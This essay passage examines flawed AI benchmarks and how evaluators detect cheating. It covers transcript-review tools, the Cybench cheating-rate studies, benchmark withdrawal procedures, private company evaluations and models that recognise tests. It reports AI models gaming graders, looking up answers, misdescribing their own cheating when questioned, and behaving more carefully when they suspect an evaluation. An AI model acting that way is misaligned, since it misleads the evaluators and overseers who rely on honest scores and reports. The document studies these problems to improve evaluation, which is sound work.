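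Gema and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about MMLU, but their evidence on rankings is weak. Their most striking example is Llama 3.1 405B, which rose from 16th place in virology to first when they counted only the sound questions. But the 16th place came from a list of more than 50 models and the first place from a list of ten, among which it had originally been eighth. Only about 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound, so each was worth about 2.3 percentage points. Four models tied for first at 93%, and the worst scored 86%, a difference of three questions.

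So random errors in an answer key may do little damage to a ranking, but flaws that some systems exploit more than others can distort it. Sturm tested five systems on GTZAN and found that its faults affected them differently, so their scores were not comparable. Users of the dataset had argued that the faults were harmless for comparisons because every system faced the same recordings. In SWE-bench, the fixes leaked in the tests helped some models much more than others.

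Many people use the score itself, not just the ranking. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation, concludes that the model can handle incoming bug reports, and reorganises a team around it. Knowing that the model had ranked first would not help the director.

Sturm wanted people to keep using GTZAN, but with its contents in mind. For example, a researcher could delete duplicate recordings and keep each artist's work on one side of the train-test split. Ganhotra similarly proposes that coding leaderboards publish audit results, any requirements hidden in the tests, leak checks, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. Publishing both scores would let readers compare new models with older ones without having to trust the inflated score. It would also require companies to release the list of suspect tasks, which OpenAI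 did not do when it rejected Verified and Pro.

### Withdrawing a benchmark

Some flaws are too serious for a second score to fix, but there is no standard way to withdraw a dataset. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that creators often take a dataset down without explaining why or telling people to stop using it, and that the explanations that do exist are scattered across news articles, papers and personal websites. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls withdrawn datasets that people still use "zombie datasets". It cites research that traced six popular ones, withdrawn for reasons such as privacy violations and offensive images. Some remain as parts of newer datasets, where users may not recognise them.

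The repositories paper proposes that creators file a standard report on why they withdrew a dataset and what users should do. The report would stay on a permanent page linked to the dataset's identifier, even after the data was removed.

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, go further and propose a procedure for benchmarks in particular. They list seven possible grounds for withdrawal, including contamination, many labelling errors, scores so close to the maximum that they no longer separate models, and a task that nobody needs any more. They deliberately set no thresholds, preferring to let precedents build up as in case law. The procedure has three stages:

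- **Assessment.** Reviewers decide whether to withdraw the whole benchmark or only the faulty part. Its makers can appeal.
- **Reporting.** A public report gives the evidence, names an alternative if there is one, and explains how to interpret past scores.
- **Notification.** A notice appears wherever the benchmark was originally published, like the retraction notice on a paper, and important users hear directly.

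San Joaquin and colleagues propose letting governments, industry bodies or public-interest groups start the process of withdrawing a benchmark, because its makers may have moved on and AI companies may resist a change of test that complicates their earlier claims. Under the proposal, the European Union's AI Office would keep a list of withdrawn benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons. Companies selling models in the EU would have to update their published results by a deadline.

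They expect withdrawing a benchmark to be easier than withdrawing training data, since testers can immediately run a replacement on existing models. That holds only while the models are still available and somebody pays for the runs. A replacement can also be faulty, as SWE-bench Pro and MMLU-Pro both were, so the list would need to cover successors. Their sample withdrawal report, which is partly fictional, is for SWE-bench. Seven months later, OpenAI announced in a blog post that it was abandoning the Verified version.

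## How leading AI models are checked now, and what the record implies

AI companies and governments use similar scores to judge whether a new model is safe to release, and a hidden flaw in a test can mislead them. Some safety tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. A model will look more dangerous than it is if it finds the answers online, and safer than it is if the test rejects its correct solutions. Other tests measure behaviour, and a model that recognises such a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

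These judgements are hard even with good evidence. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cheating by models makes such judgements even harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the government, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

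### Reading transcripts at scale

Discovery has become easier mainly because AI models can now read transcripts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, had far too many old transcripts for its staff to read, so it built a tool to search them for cheating. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how it works:

1. Three AI reviewers each receive a transcript, the intended solution and a list of the kinds of cheating already known on that benchmark, with examples.
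2. Each reviewer marks any cheating it finds, notes whether the cheating led directly to the right answer, and gives a confidence from 1 to 10.
3. The tool averages the reviewers' confidence and reports a case if the average is at least 5.

People then checked every reported case of successful cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who presented the results in November 2025, describe the rates as lower bounds because the tool may have missed other cases. They count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it. This applies whether or not the model knew it was doing something wrong, because the score is misleading either way.

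Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* covers five models that each tried 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed two by looking up newer versions of the code, and o4-mini passed five with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have worked as real repairs. Together these made up 7 of 2,490 runs, or 0.3%, though o4-mini's rate was 1%. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that require finding a secret string, every model tried at least once to guess the string, and none succeeded.

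*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton, used the same approach on a wider range of tasks. It ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. An AI-assisted search of the transcripts from four of the benchmarks found agents looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, which hosts many test sets, instead of doing the task. It also found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, which a table of scores would not show.

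The search also exposed a flaw in the group's own work. An agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. One scaffold for the customer-service benchmark had leaked data, which invalidated its results after the group had paid for the runs. Like the PASCAL team with its blue strips, Kapoor and colleagues found the flaw only because they applied their method to their own work.

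Even with AI readers, most transcripts may go unread. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) covers 2,184 of about 25,000 transcripts, or 9%. A leaderboard also needs continual upkeep. According to Princeton University's *HAL*, its team declared one of the nine benchmarks solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a newer scaffold and the team had corrected some grading errors by hand. The team has since paused adding new models.

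Companies run similar checks on their own results. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web, where it may also come across the benchmark's answers. In a 2026 correction to the report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that an improved detector had found three more unintended solutions in the model's best single-agent run. The company marked all three wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a run that used several agents, the detector flagged 11 solutions. This time Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved 8.

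The correction was tiny, but it shows that how flagged answers are handled matters. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the team of agents' score almost four times as much as rerunning them did. In coding tests, too, leading models could work out for themselves most of the fixes they had copied.

People who check the flagged cases can still misjudge them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's explanations sounded so honest that peralice suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported.

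An auditor has to examine what a model did, because the model may not disclose its own cheating, even when asked. AISI used an AI monitor to find attempted cheating in its hacking tests and then questioned the models about it. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

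### One benchmark, two cheating rates

Two studies of cheating on the Cybench benchmark measured different things. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of its transcripts. Eight months later, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reported cheating in 37.1% of passes and called the true problem an order of magnitude worse than earlier audits had suggested.

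| | CAISI | Kouremetis |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, the newest being GPT-5 | 22, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Tasks | 40 | 23 of medium difficulty |
| Access to the web | Through general coding tools | Through purpose-built search and page-reading tools as well |
| What counts | Cheating that led directly to the answer | A pass with any sign of cheating along the way |
| Share of what | All runs | Successful runs only |
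| Result | 0.3% | 37.1% |

The difference in denominators is easy to remove. In the Dreadnode study, models passed 41.5% of the tasks, and they passed 26.1% without any sign of cheating. The remaining 15.4% of runs were passes with cheating, and

15.4 / 41.5 = 37.1%.

Measured as a share of all runs, as CAISI did, the rate is therefore 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's figure.

The models probably explain part of the remaining gap. CAISI found only four successful cases on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, both among the most capable models it tested. The other 12 models had none, which lowered the average. The tools probably matter too. Dreadnode gave its agents a search engine and, in the main condition, no rule against using it, so many of the models it counts as cheating broke no instruction. This is still cheating by CAISI's definition, because the evaluator wanted to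 measure hacking, not searching. AISI counts only actions outside the task's scope or against its rules, so it would have to decide whether using an unrestricted search engine was within scope.

The broader definition also affects what the study can show about ability. Nobody has rerun these puzzles with the answers blocked, so the models' real success rate is unknown. Kouremetis calls the 26.1% the "honest" measure of what the models can do, but a model that looked up an answer might have solved the puzzle anyway. If that were true of two-thirds of the passes with cheating, roughly the proportion found in one coding test, the real rate would be about 36%, much closer to the published 41.5% than to 26.1%.

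Kouremetis also tested whether instructions reduce cheating. A mild version told the models to solve the puzzles legitimately and not to search for solutions. A severe version listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The share of runs with an attempt at cheating, successful or not, fell from 33.0% with no rule to 8.5% with the severe one. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the severe instruction, and four cheated more when warned than when not. Clear rules take little effort to write and are evidently worth having, but a tester can't assume that models will follow them.

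It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. NIST's *Background* cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who made some benchmark tasks impossible to pass without cheating and found that more capable models generally cheated at higher rates. AISI saw no such trend in its hacking tests, where every model attempted to cheat, and suggests that a developer's training methods matter more than capability. Testers therefore need to measure the cheating rate separately for each model and benchmark.

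### Auditing the test before anyone takes it

Transcripts reveal a flaw only after some system has used it. AI agents can look for flaws earlier, by reading a benchmark's grading code and trying to beat it. In 2026 one such project examined 13 widely used benchmarks and found at least one serious weakness in each. It reported 45 confirmed flaws, each with a working demonstration that a system could raise its score without doing the task.

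The result shows that such loopholes are common, but not that any winner used them. Many may be like SWE-bench's stored project history in 2023, which no model could yet exploit. The builders also tested the auditing agent on 50 flaws that people had already reported. It found all 50, but only after the builders had repeatedly improved it on those same flaws. As with a model tuned on its test set, the perfect score is weak evidence of how many unknown flaws the agent would miss.

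Statistics can help find faulty questions. A team led by Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong at Stanford looked for questions that unusually many models got wrong, had a language model explain what might be wrong with each, and passed them to people for review. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) reports that 84% of the questions flagged in nine popular benchmarks had demonstrable flaws. In one benchmark, the grader accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00".

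That makes the reviewers' work much more efficient, since they find a fault in more than eight of every ten questions they open. But that rate doesn't measure what share of all the faulty questions the method finds. Searching for questions that many models fail also works better for finding flaws that lower scores than for finding unintended cues, which help models get questions right. In SNLI, such a search would never have singled out a hypothesis for containing "nobody".

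In the article's most striking example, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after one correction. Unlike random errors in an answer key, a grader that rejects a particular way of writing an answer may repeatedly penalise the same model. Koyejo describes benchmark makers' reaction to the work as "mixed", because most want more reliable tests but many are reluctant to commit to maintaining theirs.

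### Evidence that stays inside the company

All of these methods require something to examine, but companies increasingly report results that outsiders can't check. Ganhotra gives three examples from 2026. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the test's contents or how anyone had checked it. Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on an internal coding test, and Cursor led the launch of Composer 2.5 with scores on its own benchmark.

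Keeping a test private protects it from contamination, but outsiders could not detect a leak in Expert-SWE. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14 points on SWE-bench Pro when Cursor closed the leaks, and even half that effect would exceed GPT-5.5's lead of 4.6 points.

Safety evidence raises the same difficulty, with more at stake. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. They worked only from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".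 Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a reader of that version would conclude.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but did neither. For the next review, it gave METR much wider access, comparable to an employee's (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). That review produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help competitors.

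The new terms let METR disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers at least know where evidence is missing. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one. Stumpf's commission on Clever Hans published the wrong conclusion in good faith, and Pfungst could correct it because he could test the horse again.

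### Models that suspect a test

Another obstacle is that leading models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct, in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), is 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

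The figures are compatible because they count different things. AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read signals inside the model, and counted only transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to have shaped a real choice. But as cheema points out, Anthropic's published report gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might treat the situation as unreal and take more risks.

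One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice gave Fable 5.2 an artificial task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

To see what this could do to a safety test, suppose a model recognises a share *s* of the test's tasks as tests. If it cheats at rate *t* when it recognises a test and at rate *u* when it doesn't, the test will measure

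*st* + (1 − *s*)*u*.

With *t* = 7%, *u* = 34% and *s* = 0.9, the measured rate is 9.7%, less than a third of the 34% rate in tasks the model takes for real ones. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 34%.

The experiment is too limited to make that calculation a reliable estimate. It took a couple of days, and peralice, who calls it very tentative, deliberately chose the most telling change from earlier work. The added sentence may also have acted as a warning, much like Dreadnode's instructions, without changing what the model believed. Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the sentence, in which case even 34% is too low. The model still took shortcuts on an ordinary coding task with a weak grader.

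Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its case that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Monitoring can only partly compensate. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

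### Testing the remedies on past cases

People have proposed several remedies for undetected flaws, and the older cases offer a rough test of each.

Ganhotra's rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every score would come with a record of how people had checked the benchmark, what they removed, what they did about leaks and how much uncertainty remained. Companies' internal tests would have to meet the same standard. The rule would probably have caught IQuest-Coder's inflated score before the launch, because anyone filling in the section on leaks would have had to check whether the later fixes were still in the containers. SNLI had a better audit trail than most benchmarks have today, with published instructions and a sample of labels that people had rechecked, but the rule would still have missed the cue in it because nobody had thought of scoring the hypotheses alone.

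NIST recommends sharing transcripts and solutions so that others can audit a result, but warns that published solutions may end up in models' training data. It suggests giving them only to people who ask.

Protected access for outsiders would help most where the evidence is private. OpenAI questioned Claude and Gemini, but could show only that they had memorised some of the fixes from SWE-bench Verified. An auditor with access to the training data could have counted how many fixes the data contained. Access would not have helped with the GTZAN music collection, which was already public. Such access is also scarce. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), each of which had to agree to take part. A company that can end the arrangement has some influence over the auditor, even if it never ends it.

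Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security holes. Benchmark makers or AI companies could likewise pay for reports of flaws, which would address the poor rewards for auditing. Payment might well have shortened the wait between Luke Oakden-Rayner's first doubts about CheXNet and the measurements, which required a lot of labelling by hand. It would have helped much less with the hospital cue in pneumonia detectors, because money doesn't give an outsider access to patients' X-rays from three hospital systems.

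The sponsor would also have to define what counts as a flaw, because the same transcript could qualify for payment under one of the definitions used by CAISI and Dreadnode but not the other. An AI agent can now produce 45 working exploits, so a sponsor that paid for every loophole would soon run out of money. Paying only for flaws that had changed a published score would avoid this but leave dormant flaws for models to find.

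Private test sets prevent contamination better than anything else. Had the GPQA questions stayed private, the makers of Soofi S could not have trained on them by accident. But a private test can contain the same cues as a public one, and its grading can have loopholes. The organisers of the PASCAL contest withheld the labels of the 2007 test pictures, but the copyright tags were still in the pictures. The highest rate of successful cheating that CAISI reported, 4.8%, was on its own non-public version of a software-vulnerability benchmark. The answers were not on the web, but models satisfied the grader without using the vulnerability the task was about.

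Routine checks of what a system uses take the least work. Before announcing a score, a team would run a partial-input baseline and check whether irrelevant changes to the input alter the answers. The cancer classifiers published in *Nature* in 2020, which could work without any microbes, would have failed such checks immediately. The PASCAL annotators had drawn a box around every horse, so a contestant could have blanked out the boxes and checked whether the classifier still reported horses. The EEG network's score would have looked suspicious as soon as somebody gave the network a single millisecond of each recording.

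Seven flaws in the earlier table took more than a year to find. Such checks could have exposed at least three of them on the day of the announcement: the PASCAL tag, the SNLI clues and the drifting brain signals. They would have missed KataGo's weakness, because a strong program should need every part of a Go position, and nobody knew to test positions with a large ring of stones. Researchers had to train an opponent specifically to find the weakness.

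Current models also need a check for whether test awareness changes their behaviour. The tester runs two versions of a task that differ only in how much they look like a test, a comparison cheema found missing from Anthropic's report. It is hard to make the less test-like version convincing. If both versions look equally like a test to the model, its behaviour will match across the two, and the tester may wrongly conclude that test awareness makes no difference.
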